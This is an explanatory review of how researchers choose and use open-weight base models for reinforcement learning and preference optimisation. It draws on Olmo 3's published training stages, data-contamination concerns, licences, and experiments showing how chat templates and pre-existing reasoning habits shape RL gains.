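# Open-weight base models as starting points for reinforcement learning and preference-optimisation research

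## What a base model is and how it is trained further

A base model is a large language model that has learned to predict text but has not yet had dedicated training as an assistant. Developers turn base models into chatbots and reasoning systems through further training, called post-training. Most public research on two forms of post-training, reinforcement learning and preference optimisation, starts with a model that someone else has trained and released.

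Researchers usually start from an existing base model mostly because training one is expensive. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full account of building a 32-billion-parameter model at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. The work took about 56 days on 1,024 H100 processors, and about 47 of those days went on the base model. At two dollars per processor-hour, the total comes to $2.75 million. A university group studying what reinforcement learning does to a model can rarely pay for such a run first, so it downloads a model instead, and its experiment begins with everything the developer put into that model.

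### Next-token prediction

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, a model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In training on real text, the loss at each position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is about 0.69 if that probability was 1 in 2, and about 4.6 if it was 1 in 100. An optimiser then adjusts the weights, the billions of numbers that determine the model's output, to reduce the loss. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next token at each position. To generate text, software samples a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats.

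This procedure does not reward helpful replies. Given the text "A train covers 60 km in 45 minutes. What is its average speed?", a base model might continue with four multiple-choice options or a second question about a cyclist, because lines like this often come from exercise sheets. An instruct model, which is a base model trained further to follow instructions, would more likely work out that 45 minutes is three quarters of an hour and answer 80 km/h.

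The base model may well be capable of the same answer, but it needs a prompt in which an answer is the likely continuation. Evaluators therefore often put several solved problems before the new one. In *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek-AI (2026) tested its largest base model on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, with eight solved examples in the prompt. The model got 92.6% right.

Instruct models also use a chat template, which is fixed text and special markers that show where the user's message ends and the reply begins. Base models handle these markers badly. When Ettinger and colleagues included conversations with the markers in late next-token training, the model began inserting markers throughout its answers. Its GSM8K score fell from 49.43 to 0, mostly because the scoring program could no longer find the answers. The score was 46.02 when ordinary words replaced the markers. The team left the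 markers out until the next phase of training.

### One model, stage by stage

Olmo 3 is a good example to follow because its makers published the data for every stage. For **pre-training**, the long first stage, they assembled 5.9 trillion tokens, about three quarters from web pages and most of the rest from academic PDFs (13.6%) and code on GitHub (6.9%). The web portion started as 252.6 billion crawled documents. Filters for spam, length, repetition and language left 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. The team held back question-and-answer exercises, partly because there are too few of them to matter at this scale and partly because their outsized effect on test scores makes it harder to compare other sources. Pre-training of the 32-billion-parameter model stopped after 5.5 trillion tokens, when it scored 48.4 on the team's combined mathematics tests.

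**Mid-training** keeps the same next-token loss but changes the training text. Here the team used 100 billion selected tokens. Roughly a fifth was synthetic mathematics, another fifth was code, 14% was question-answering material, 8% was worked reasoning and 6% was examples of instruction-following. The rest was web pages and PDFs. The team ran the stage twice with different random seeds and averaged the two sets of weights. The mathematics score rose to 69.7, and the code score rose from 29.8 to 39.7. The team then trained the model on another 100 billion tokens, about a third of them from long documents, which extended the text it can handle at once from 8,192 tokens to 65,536. The mathematics score fell to 61.4 during this training.

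The institute released the final checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from this process as its base model. "Base" is a loose term, because this model had already been trained on reasoning traces and instructions before post-training began.

**Supervised fine-tuning** (SFT) trains the model to imitate example responses to prompts. The SFT data for the reasoning version, Olmo 3 Think, contains about 2.25 million examples. Other language models, mainly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, wrote most of the responses, each with a long chain of reasoning before the answer. About 86,000 of the prompts concern safety, so SFT is one of the stages where the model learns to refuse requests.

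The next stage was preference optimisation with Direct Preference Optimization (**DPO**), which makes the preferred response in a pair more likely relative to the rejected one. For each of 200,000 prompts, the team took the preferred response from a 32-billion-parameter model in Alibaba's Qwen3 family and the rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model in the same family. Further imitation of the larger model's responses had made Olmo 3 worse, but training on the contrast between good and bad responses still helped.

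In the final stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (**RLVR**), the data contain prompts and a way to check responses, but no responses to copy. The model produces several responses to each prompt, a program scores them, and the update makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. Olmo 3 uses a variant of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which judges each response against the others in its group. Its data for this stage contain about 105,000 prompts. The checker compares mathematics answers with a reference, runs tests on code, and looks for each required feature in responses to precise instructions. A fifth of the prompts are open conversation, which has no such checker, so a second language model scores those responses between 0 and 1, and their rewards are not strictly verifiable.

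This stage is slow because the model has to generate so much text. Rollouts, the complete responses the model produces during training, averaged about 14,600 tokens, and the team used roughly five times as much computing on them as on updating the 32-billion-parameter model. The team first stopped training after 750 steps, then continued to 2,300 and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think.

| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After 750 RLVR steps | After 2,300 RLVR steps |
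|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v3 (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFEval (obeying explicit constraints) | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat, scored by a model) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| Safety tests | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

Repeat runs differ by about a point on IFEval and AlpacaEval, so small gaps in those rows mean little. The larger changes show that the stages improve different skills and sometimes reverse one another's gains. DPO produced most of the gain in programming. Reinforcement learning did far more for following explicit constraints, while the chat score returned to its level after SFT. The safety score rose most during the long final run, even though safety was not one of that stage's four prompt categories.

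The team also used the same family of base models to train Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without a reasoning trace, and Olmo 3 RL-Zero. For RL-Zero, the team applied reinforcement learning directly to the 7-billion-parameter base model without SFT or DPO first, an approach researchers call zero RL.

### Open weights, open data and chat interfaces

A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights and run it. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves "open source" for releases that add the training data and code, as Olmo does; these are also commonly called "fully open". NVIDIA's Nemotron models fall between the two, because the company publishes much, but not all, of the data behind them. Claude and the GPT models that OpenAI keeps on its own servers are not open-weight, since customers can use them only through the developer's interface. An open-weight release may leave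 out the base model. For example, Alibaba released the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 only in its post-trained form.

Research on further training needs access to a model's weights because training changes them. It also needs token probabilities, which a chat interface does not display. Reinforcement learning compares the probability of each token before and after an update, and DPO compares probabilities from the model in training with those from a frozen earlier copy, the reference model. A chat interface returns only text, and the system behind it has already gone through every training stage. The company that runs the system can replace it at any time, and then nobody can repeat the experiment.

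Some research questions can't be answered with a model's weights alone. Ettinger and colleagues object that the leading public work on RLVR had used models with undisclosed pre-training or mid-training data. If that data contained the test questions (contamination), a higher score after reinforcement learning might reflect memorisation as much as better reasoning. For RL-Zero, they removed overlaps between the reinforcement-learning prompts and the earlier training data. Researchers can often compare two algorithms on the same checkpoint without seeing its training data, but they need that data to study where an ability came from.

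### Three kinds of further training

In **self-training**, a model generates its own training data, usually by answering prompts. A rule then selects or scores the answers, and the model trains on the results. The rule may use known answers, a program, or only the model's own outputs, such as the answer it gives most often.

**Reasoning fine-tuning** trains a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. The model can learn by imitating worked solutions, by reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers, or by both in turn.

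**Preference optimisation** trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, making the preferred response more likely relative to the other. The preference can come from a person, from a judging model or, as in Olmo 3, from a rule of thumb about which of two models is better.

These categories overlap. A model that learns mathematics from its own checked answers belongs in the first two at once.

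### How the recipes changed

Olmo 3's training stages derive from those of InstructGPT, which OpenAI built on its base model GPT-3. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 on human demonstrations, trained a separate reward model on people's comparisons between outputs, and then used reinforcement learning to increase the scores that the reward model gave the fine-tuned model's outputs. InstructGPT has the same architecture as GPT-3 and differs only in its fine-tuning on human data.

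*Tulu 3* (2024), also from the Allen Institute, kept supervised fine-tuning as the first stage, then added preference tuning on pairs that compared the model's own responses with those of other models. Its new final stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which replaces a learned reward model with a check on the answer. The team released the data, code and recipe, so outsiders could change one stage and rerun the rest.

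Reinforcement learning was central to the training of DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Lambert (2026) describes the process in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*. DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero by applying GRPO directly to the base model, without SFT. R1-Zero's reasoning outputs supplied some of the data used to start R1's training, which had four stages: supervised training on reasoning, reinforcement learning for reasoning, a second round of supervised training on the better responses from a large sample of the model's own, and a final round of reinforcement learning.

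According to Lambert, recipes changed more in the year to November 2026 than in the three years before it. The new pattern trains several specialists and combines them. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (Xiaomi LLM-Core team, 2026) describes one example, in which the team adopted this pattern because training on one skill tended to damage others. After a general SFT stage, the team trained separate teacher models for areas such as mathematics, coding and search, many of them by reinforcement learning. A single student model then learned from all the teachers by on-policy distillation. The student writes a response, and the teacher for that subject supplies its own probability for each token. The update reinforces tokens that the teacher finds more likely than the student did and discourages those it finds less likely. The student therefore gets feedback on every token, rather than the single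 score that a pass-or-fail check gives for thousands of tokens.

The student's score on AIME 2025 rose from 89.3 to 94.1, slightly above the best teacher's 93.9. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, it rose from 67.8 to 73.4, against the teacher's 74.2. The student was further behind the best teacher on the web-research test BrowseComp, scoring 45.4 against 51.7, and its creative-writing score fell from 90.1 to 86.2.

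Other developers took up the method within months. DeepSeek-AI used more than ten teachers for DeepSeek-V4, each trained with SFT and then GRPO, and dropped the mixed reinforcement-learning stage of its earlier pipeline. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes distilling twelve specialists into one model. NVIDIA relied on consecutive rounds of reinforcement learning until *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which added distillation from several teachers. Developers still use the older sequence for smaller models, though. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA's larger model goes through SFT, reinforcement learning, specialist training and distillation, while the smaller one goes through only SFT and RLVR.

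The specialists in these recipes usually descend from one shared checkpoint, and this shared origin matters. When *MOPD* (2026) replaced a mathematics teacher of the same origin as the student with a stronger outside model, training became unstable, and one version collapsed at around step 18. Specialists with a shared origin can still diverge too far for simple methods to work well. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) tested six specialists that had diverged substantially, and the best method of merging their weights recovered 42.3% of their average gain over the student. The paper's own distillation recipe, which first merges the student with the specialists and then distils, recovered 97.0%.

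Full recipes of this kind are becoming too expensive for most public groups. Pre-training used over 90% of the computing for Olmo 3. Lambert cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pre-training at Anthropic and OpenAI combined fell from 67% of computing in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while post-training and reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 55%. Public researchers more often take one released checkpoint and study a single training stage on it.

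## How researchers choose a released model

Memory limits rule out most models before researchers consider anything else. Training with Adam, the usual optimiser, takes about 16 bytes per parameter to hold the weights, their gradients, a more precise copy of the weights and two running averages. A 7-billion-parameter model therefore needs 112 gigabytes, and a 32-billion-parameter one needs 512. A machine with eight 80-gigabyte processors has 640 gigabytes in total, and reinforcement learning needs a good part of that for generating rollouts.

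Training time also limits which models researchers can use. Ettinger and colleagues spent 21 days on 224 processors extending the reinforcement-learning run behind Olmo 3.1 Think. Eight of the same processors would need about 19 months for the same work. Mixture-of-experts models need less computation to generate text because they send each token through only some of their weights, but all the weights still have to fit in memory.

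Among the models that fit, researchers want one that can already do the task some of the time. With GRPO, a model learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong, and if it already gets nearly everything right, there is little improvement left to measure.

Public training data lets researchers check for contamination. Intermediate checkpoints let them start the same experiment before and after a given stage of earlier training. Reinforcement learning usually pairs a training program with a separate engine for fast generation, such as vLLM or SGLang, and both must support the model's architecture. If earlier papers used the same model, researchers can compare new results with the published ones without rerunning the old methods.

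No model does well on all of these. The strongest open-weight models tend to come without their data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. The model used in the most earlier papers may also have the least trustworthy scores. *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice* (2025) avoided Alibaba's Qwen2.5 because of possible contamination, and Meta's Llama because it trained unstably in early experiments and sometimes got worse. It used the 4- and 8-billion-parameter base models of Qwen3 instead. The choice is reasonable, but excluding a model family because reinforcement learning works badly on it limits what the results can show about reinforcement learning.

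### Which models researchers use

In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied how researchers use released weights. For each of eight model families, they reviewed up to 100 of the most-cited papers that named the family in the title or abstract. Of the 516 different papers in the sample, which dated from 2019 to 2024, 242 used a model in a way that required its weights.

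About two thirds of those papers fine-tuned a model. Just over a quarter examined a model's internals, and a similar share compressed one to make it cheaper to run. Only 8% continued pre-training, and the team suspects this is because most groups lack the data and computing it takes. Nearly 90% of the papers had university authors and about half had company authors. In the comparison papers on GPT-4 and Claude 3, researchers almost always only prompted the models. The team needed a separate search to find eight papers that fine-tuned a closed model.

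Mistral appeared in 66 of the papers that needed weights, Llama 2 in 58, Llama 3 in 50, GPT-2 in 49, and the first two generations of Qwen in 17 combined. The team chose the families in advance and capped each at 100 papers, so these counts don't measure market share. The sample ends in 2024, and its eight families don't include Qwen2.5 or OLMo.

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 models on Hugging Face, the main site for publishing weights. It counted derivatives, which are uploaded models whose makers name a tracked model as the starting point. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Llama's share peaked at 44% in August 2024, then fell to 11%, and Google's Gemma has held at about 10%. The Allen Institute's models had 14.8 million downloads between August 2025 and March 2026, while Qwen's had 153.6 million in February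 2026 alone. Automated tests and bots inflate download counts, especially for small models.

Most derivatives do not come from research papers, and many papers are published without an uploaded model, so counts of papers give a different picture. WIRED analysed more than 5,000 NeurIPS papers and found that Llama was a key element in more than 100 from Chinese institutions, while Qwen featured in more than 60 with US authors, according to The Deep View's *Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand* (2026). Keenable's *Llama remains research's dominant open model* (2026), an automatically generated report, searched the titles and abstracts of 277,735 machine-learning preprints. Between July and late August 2026, 1.92% mentioned Llama, 1.30% Qwen, 0.88% Gemma and 0.18% OLMo.

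Qwen has about six times as many new derivatives as Llama but is mentioned in fewer abstracts. Part of this discrepancy may arise because a paper about a training algorithm can name its starting model only in the experiments section. These counts don't separate reinforcement learning from other research, so they can't show how many RLVR papers start from each family.

### How Qwen2.5 became the default

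Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024, four months before DeepSeek-R1 drew many researchers to reinforcement learning with checkable answers. The family ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, so almost any group could find a size that fitted its machines, and it included a separate mathematics line, Qwen2.5-Math. Lambert and Brand date Qwen's rise as a base for derivative models to this release. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* attributes the adoption of Chinese models mainly to their being the most capable open models available, and secondarily to their licences, sizes and documentation. Llama lost ground after Llama 4 came out in April 2025, and by the end of that year Meta was no longer updating the family.

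Many mathematics papers then used the same few checkpoints. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) lists eleven studies from 2025 that applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5. Some used few labelled problems or none. Others rewarded confident or self-consistent answers, and one used random rewards. Many reported large gains on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the methods failed to transfer to Llama or OLMo.

Each new paper made the next one more likely to start from the same model, because researchers had to compare their methods with earlier ones. *BV-Blend* (2026), a paper on making this kind of training more stable, still used Qwen2.5-Math-7B for its main experiments, 21 months after the family came out. It repeated them on three other models as a robustness check. Two were also Qwen2.5 models, and the third, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, came from another developer.

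### Releases aimed at researchers

Many popular open-weight models are a poor fit for this work because they have already been through post-training. Of the ten most-downloaded models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in Lambert and Brand's list from May 2026, only two are base models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models only in post-trained form. Within the Qwen3 family, only some sizes have a base version.

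Companies sometimes release a base model after its post-trained version. The Chinese company Ant published two post-trained Ling-3.0 models in early August 2026, and a developer then asked on Hugging Face for the base version of the smaller one, which looked affordable for reinforcement learning on a limited budget. Ant released base weights for both on 20 August, nine days after the smaller model came out, according to 智东西's *开发者要基座模型，蚂蚁真给了！6大训练关键节点同步开源* (2026).

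Several developers now publish base models with researchers in mind, and they differ mostly in how much of the training process they expose.

| Release | Parameters | Stages or checkpoints on offer | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity Large (Arcee AI) | 398B, 13B active per token | 10T tokens, before annealing; 17T tokens, after annealing | Described in outline |
| Ling-3.0 (Ant) | 7.9B, 1.3B active; 124B, 5.1B active | After pre-training, after mid-training, after merging | Not in the announced release |
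| Olmo 3 (Allen Institute) | 7B; 32B | Every stage | Public |
| Olmicro (Allen Institute) | Five sizes, 275M to 2.7B | 1,707 checkpoints over three stages | Public |
| Marin Snowball (Open Athena) | 67B, 2B active | A public record of the 14 post-trained models in the release's lineage | Public |
| Prelude 9B (OpenEuroLLM) | 9.1B | Before and after annealing, plus regular intermediate checkpoints | Public up to annealing, the rest to follow |

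Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-TrueBase* is a checkpoint from before annealing, the stage towards the end of training when developers shrink the learning rate (the size of each weight update) and often switch to more selective data. Its training included no instruction data. The American company presents this as rare, arguing in its launch post, *Trinity Large*, that most models released as "base" were trained on some instruction data.

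Arcee AI's finished model, *Trinity-Large-Base*, scores 65.2% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, while TrueBase, an earlier checkpoint, scores 48.2%. On GSM8K the scores are 91.4% and 80.4%. Researchers can't attribute the difference to annealing alone, because the finished model was also trained on 7 trillion more tokens from two further data phases. Arcee recommends Trinity-Large-Base for fine-tuning and TrueBase for studying pre-training.

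Even TrueBase does not show what a model learns from human writing alone. Arcee's data supplier generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for the full 17-trillion-token run. If the run used all of them, at least 1 trillion must have been in the first 10 trillion tokens, on which TrueBase was trained, since only 7 trillion came afterwards.

Ant's six checkpoints, three for each model, divide the process more finely. The first is from the end of pre-training and the second is from the end of mid-training. The third is a weighted average of several checkpoints, which Ant uses instead of annealing. A group could run the same reinforcement learning from all three to see how much mid-training changes the gain. Both models were trained with the same recipe, so the group could also try a method on the small model before spending the compute to test it on the large one.

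Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* describes the cheapest option. Olmicro, released on 30 November 2026, updates an idea from Pythia, a 2023 suite of models that shared one training recipe across many sizes. Its smallest model takes about a day to pre-train on one machine with eight of NVIDIA's B300 processors, so a small group could change the pre-training data and retrain from scratch. A trend line through the four smaller models predicted the largest one's average benchmark score to within 0.3 points. Ai2 also found that post-training substantially improved mathematical reasoning even in the smallest models. One drawback is that four fifths of the layers are recurrent instead of using standard attention, so a group should check that its training and generation software supports them.

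Olmo 3 is larger and more capable than Marin Snowball, and its RL-Zero version gives researchers a public baseline. Marin Snowball is more useful for studying post-training as a whole. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) describes how the team made design choices in pre-training to speed up generation for reinforcement learning, then recorded the data, code and decisions behind more than 100 post-trained checkpoints. Most of these checkpoints got worse on at least some benchmarks, a result that published recipes rarely show. Feuer puts the final model nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size.

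OpenEuroLLM, a European consortium, trained *Prelude 9B* on about 10 trillion tokens in some 35 languages. The model closely follows the Qwen3 architecture and runs in vLLM and SGLang without modification. According to the consortium's project page, OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude*, checkpoints are 2,400 updates apart, or about 20 billion tokens. Researchers can already start from a checkpoint before or after annealing, but they can't yet inspect the annealing data.

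### Licences

A model's licence matters most when a group wants to publish its trained model or use one model's answers to train another. In October 2026 Lambert listed Qwen, gpt-oss and Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, and DeepSeek, GLM-5.2 and MiMo under MIT. Arcee and OpenEuroLLM also use Apache 2.0. Both licences let people modify and redistribute a model as long as they keep the licence notice.

Other developers write their own terms. Those for Kimi K3 and Meta's Muse Spark Open require a separate agreement from companies that sell access to the model and pass $20 million in revenue, and those for GLM-5.3 require a security review once revenue passes $10 billion. These revenue thresholds hardly affect a university, but rules on use can. The terms for Gemma 1 to 3 even allow Google to restrict use remotely. Lambert notes that courts have not tested much of this.

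Llama's licence terms differ between versions. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, the licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 forbid using the models' outputs to train another AI model, but Meta allows it with attribution from Llama 3.1 onwards. The attribution terms in Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* also cover models trained on Llama's outputs. For example, a group that fine-tunes Qwen on worked solutions sampled from Llama 3.2 has to begin the new model's name with "Llama", but only if it distributes the model or makes it available.

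### An example with eight processors

Suppose a university group has one machine with eight 80 GB GPUs. It wants to know whether its new way of scoring answers in GRPO teaches a model mathematics better than a plain right-or-wrong reward.

Trinity Large is too large, since its weights alone take about 800 gigabytes at the usual 16-bit precision. Fully training Snowball would need over 1,000 gigabytes. A 32-billion-parameter model might just fit with careful engineering, but the group could complete perhaps one short run, and one run is weak evidence, as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) shows. The paper trained the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 to answer questions with a search tool, using a single machine with four processors. The model was small enough to test three reward rules with three random seeds each. Rewarding only exact matches gave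 the worst results with every seed, even when the results were measured by exact matches. The order of the other two rules changed from seed to seed, so a group with only one run of each would have picked a winner by chance. The paper used only one model and one training corpus, and it limits its conclusions accordingly.

If the group starts from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it can compare its result directly with dozens of published scores, and it could conclude that its rule beats earlier ones on that checkpoint. But it couldn't tell whether the model had become better at reasoning or at recalling problems from its undisclosed training data, and it would have little reason to expect the same gain on other models. Qwen3-8B-Base is newer and has less documented contamination, but Alibaba has not published its training data either.

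A research group that starts from the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model can search the training data for its test questions and for worked solutions like the ones its own model learns to write. If the test questions are absent, the group could claim that a gain did not come from memorising them. Fewer published results use this base model, so the group would have to run the competing methods itself.

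The group could use Ling-3.0-tiny-base to test a slightly different question, whether the new rule helps only after mid-training on worked mathematics, by running both rewards from the checkpoints before and after that stage. Generation would take little compute because only 1.3 billion parameters are active for each token, but the group could not look up what the mid-training data contained. With Olmicro, the group could do many more runs, at five sizes, and could see whether the rule's advantage grows or shrinks between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters. They would need a separate test to find out whether the trend continues at 7 billion.

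For the group's original question, testing two model families would be more useful than testing one larger model. The group could settle the details of its method on a small Olmicro model, then compare both reward rules on Olmo 3 7B and Qwen3-8B-Base with three seeds each, for twelve runs in all. A further run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B would let readers compare the results with the older papers. If the new rule does better on both families, the group has evidence that the rule itself helps. If it does better only on Qwen, the gain probably depends on something in the starting model, and the group will struggle to find out what without Alibaba's data.

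## What earlier training puts into a base model

Two base models of the same size can respond very differently to the same reinforcement learning, because a reward acts only on answers the model already produces. Earlier training shapes those answers and affects whether the model ever goes back to correct a mistake in them.

Suppose a model trained with GRPO samples 16 answers to a problem and two are correct. With a reward of 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, the mean reward is 0.125. GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, so each correct answer gets a weight of about 2.6 and each wrong one about −0.4. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the two correct answers, including those in any sentence that checks the result. If checks appear more often in correct answers than in wrong ones, the model will check its work more often as training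 continues.

If a model never checks its work, reinforcement learning has no checks to reinforce. If one answer in 100 includes a check, a group of 16 sampled answers has about a 15% chance of containing at least one. At one in 10,000, the chance is about 0.16%, and the answer with the check also has to be correct to be reinforced. Two models with the same starting score can therefore improve at very different rates.

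### Chat templates and the starting score

The text around a question can determine whether a base model tries to answer it. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested six base models on 500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. Each question was presented either alone or inside one of two chat templates. The R1 template, which DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, describes a conversation in which an assistant reasons and then answers, with tags around each part. The other template came from Qwen's mathematics models. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each response tried to answer the question or just continued the text.

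The Qwen2.5 models tried to answer every question when prompted with the question alone, without a template. The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often with the R1 template. DeepSeek-V3-Base, from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, had the lowest answering rate without a template, so Liu and colleagues describe it as nearly a pure base model.

The format also had a large effect on accuracy. These are the average scores of two Qwen2.5-Math models on five mathematics tests, before any reinforcement learning:

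| Format of the prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Four solved examples, then the question | 19.7 | 23.8 |
| R1 template | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen's mathematics template | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| The question alone | 33.1 | 38.2 |

The larger model's score fell from 38.2 to zero with no change to its weights. Qwen2.5-Math's pre-training included question-and-answer pairs from chat data. Liu and colleagues suspect, though outsiders can't check, that Alibaba joined each question directly to its answer as plain text. This would explain why the models do best with no template.

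Template effects can make reinforcement learning look more powerful than it is. Liu and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with each of the three formats, using a modified version of GRPO. With a suitable set of training questions, all three runs reached about 40%. The run with the R1 template gained about 32 points, while the run with no template gained about 7, so most of the larger gain was accuracy that the R1 template had suppressed in the starting model. The paper's best model, trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B with Qwen's template, shows the same effect. It scored 51.4, which is 25 points above the starting model with that template but only 13 above the starting model with no template.

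The template also affected which training questions worked. With the R1 template, which suited the model badly, accuracy levelled off at a lower point when the model trained on a narrow set of questions. With Qwen's template, training on GSM8K's grade-school problems gave the best result and nearly doubled accuracy on much harder tests. Grade-school problems can't have taught the model competition mathematics, so this training probably strengthened methods it already had.

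### Self-reflection before reinforcement learning

R1-Zero attracted attention partly because it would sometimes stop in the middle of an answer and reconsider, which DeepSeek called an "aha moment". Many researchers thought this skill had emerged from reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in base models by searching their responses for phrases such as "recheck" and "think again". They then had GPT-4o-mini read the responses too, because each method alone produced false matches.

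Nearly all the base models showed some self-reflection, including DeepSeek-V3-Base, which wrote in one answer, "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, so reinforcement learning seems to have amplified an existing behaviour. Qwen2.5 models often wrote "double-check", while Llama models tended to write "think again". Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to the models' pre-training data.

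Self-reflection did not reliably improve R1-Zero's answers. Liu and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each question that had prompted some self-reflection and compared the accuracy of those with and without it. For nearly half of the questions, the reflective answers were no more accurate. The comparison covers only the finished model, so self-reflection could still have helped during training by leading the model to try more approaches.

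### Four behaviours and the Countdown game

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) added such habits to a model that lacked them to test whether the habits cause improvement. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The game needs little mathematical knowledge but requires searching through many combinations.

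Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B had similarly low scores before 250 steps of training with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm. At around step 30, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate. Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama at about 30%.

Gandhi and colleagues then used GPT-4o-mini to count four behaviours in the models' answers:

- **Verification** is checking a result, for example by comparing a total with the target.
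- **Backtracking** is dropping an approach that has failed and trying another.
- **Subgoal setting** is breaking a problem into intermediate steps.
- **Backward chaining** is working back from the goal, for example by looking for a factor of the target.

Before training, Qwen showed all four behaviours much more often than Llama. Llama-3.1-70B showed more of them than the smaller Llama but still rarely backtracked. Qwen's jump in accuracy coincided with a rise in verification and backtracking. Later in the run, Qwen stopped writing comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and tried one combination after another until it found the answer, so a count of written checks would miss this later checking.

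To test cause and effect, Gandhi and colleagues "primed" the models with a short round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote five sets of 1,000 training examples, with instructions to use only certain behaviours in each. One set contained all four behaviours, one contained only backtracking, and three paired backtracking with one other behaviour. After priming, Llama improved about as much as Qwen during reinforcement learning, and sometimes more.

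Longer answers alone did not explain the gain. Gandhi and colleagues also primed Llama with empty reasoning and with placeholder text as long as the real examples. Both versions stayed at about 30 to 35%, close to the unprimed model. When they primed Qwen with empty reasoning, it stopped using the four behaviours and lost its advantage.

Llama did just as well after priming on examples that used all four behaviours but reached wrong answers as it did after priming on examples with correct answers. The examples had apparently taught it a way of searching, and reinforcement learning then rewarded the searches that succeeded. When the priming set contained all four behaviours, reinforcement learning increased the model's use of backtracking and verification and reduced its use of the other two.

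Priming used examples from Countdown, so Gandhi and colleagues also tried more general text. They sampled 200,000 documents from each of two mathematical web collections and found that verification and backtracking were rare even there. They then built two training sets of 8.3 million tokens each, one from documents that showed these behaviours and one from documents that mostly lacked them, and used Qwen2.5-32B to rewrite both as questions, thoughts and answers. Llama matched Qwen's improvement on Countdown after next-token training on the first set, but improved little after training on the second.

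These results are good evidence that habits in the training text affect what reinforcement learning can do, but weaker evidence that natural web text can supply those habits. Qwen2.5-32B rewrote the first set with instructions to include the behaviours, so Llama may have learned partly from Qwen's style of reasoning. The experiments also cover only one game, which particularly rewards trial and error, and Gandhi and colleagues expect other tasks to depend on other behaviours.

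### Mid-training Llama for mathematics

Mid-training can build such habits on a much larger scale. In a small test, Liu and colleagues applied the same reinforcement learning, with the R1 template, to three versions of Llama-3.2-3B. The first was the original model. The second had received extra training on FineMath, a collection of mathematical web pages. They trained the third further on NuminaMath, a set of competition problems joined directly to their solutions.

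| Starting model | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| With FineMath | 6.0 | 14.8 |
| With FineMath, then NuminaMath | 0.1 | 20.7 |

The model with the lowest starting score finished with the highest score. Its low start was probably another effect of the template, because the model had learned to produce a solution straight after a problem and the R1 template put other text between them.

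In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied the same Llama model in more detail. They first ran GRPO on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B, sampling 16 answers per question. Qwen's answers grew steadily longer and more accurate. Llama began to state a final answer immediately and then repeat itself until it hit the 4,096-token limit. It improved only slightly on most tests and got worse on GSM8K.

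They then gave Llama 20 billion tokens of mid-training on different mixtures of data and repeated the reinforcement learning after each one. A carefully filtered set of mathematical web pages, MegaMath-Web-Pro, helped substantially. FineMath-4plus, a filtered version of FineMath, gave only a marginal gain, and Llama started repeating itself again. Liu and colleagues had found a clear benefit from FineMath, but they used a different algorithm and template, so it remains unclear how useful that data is.

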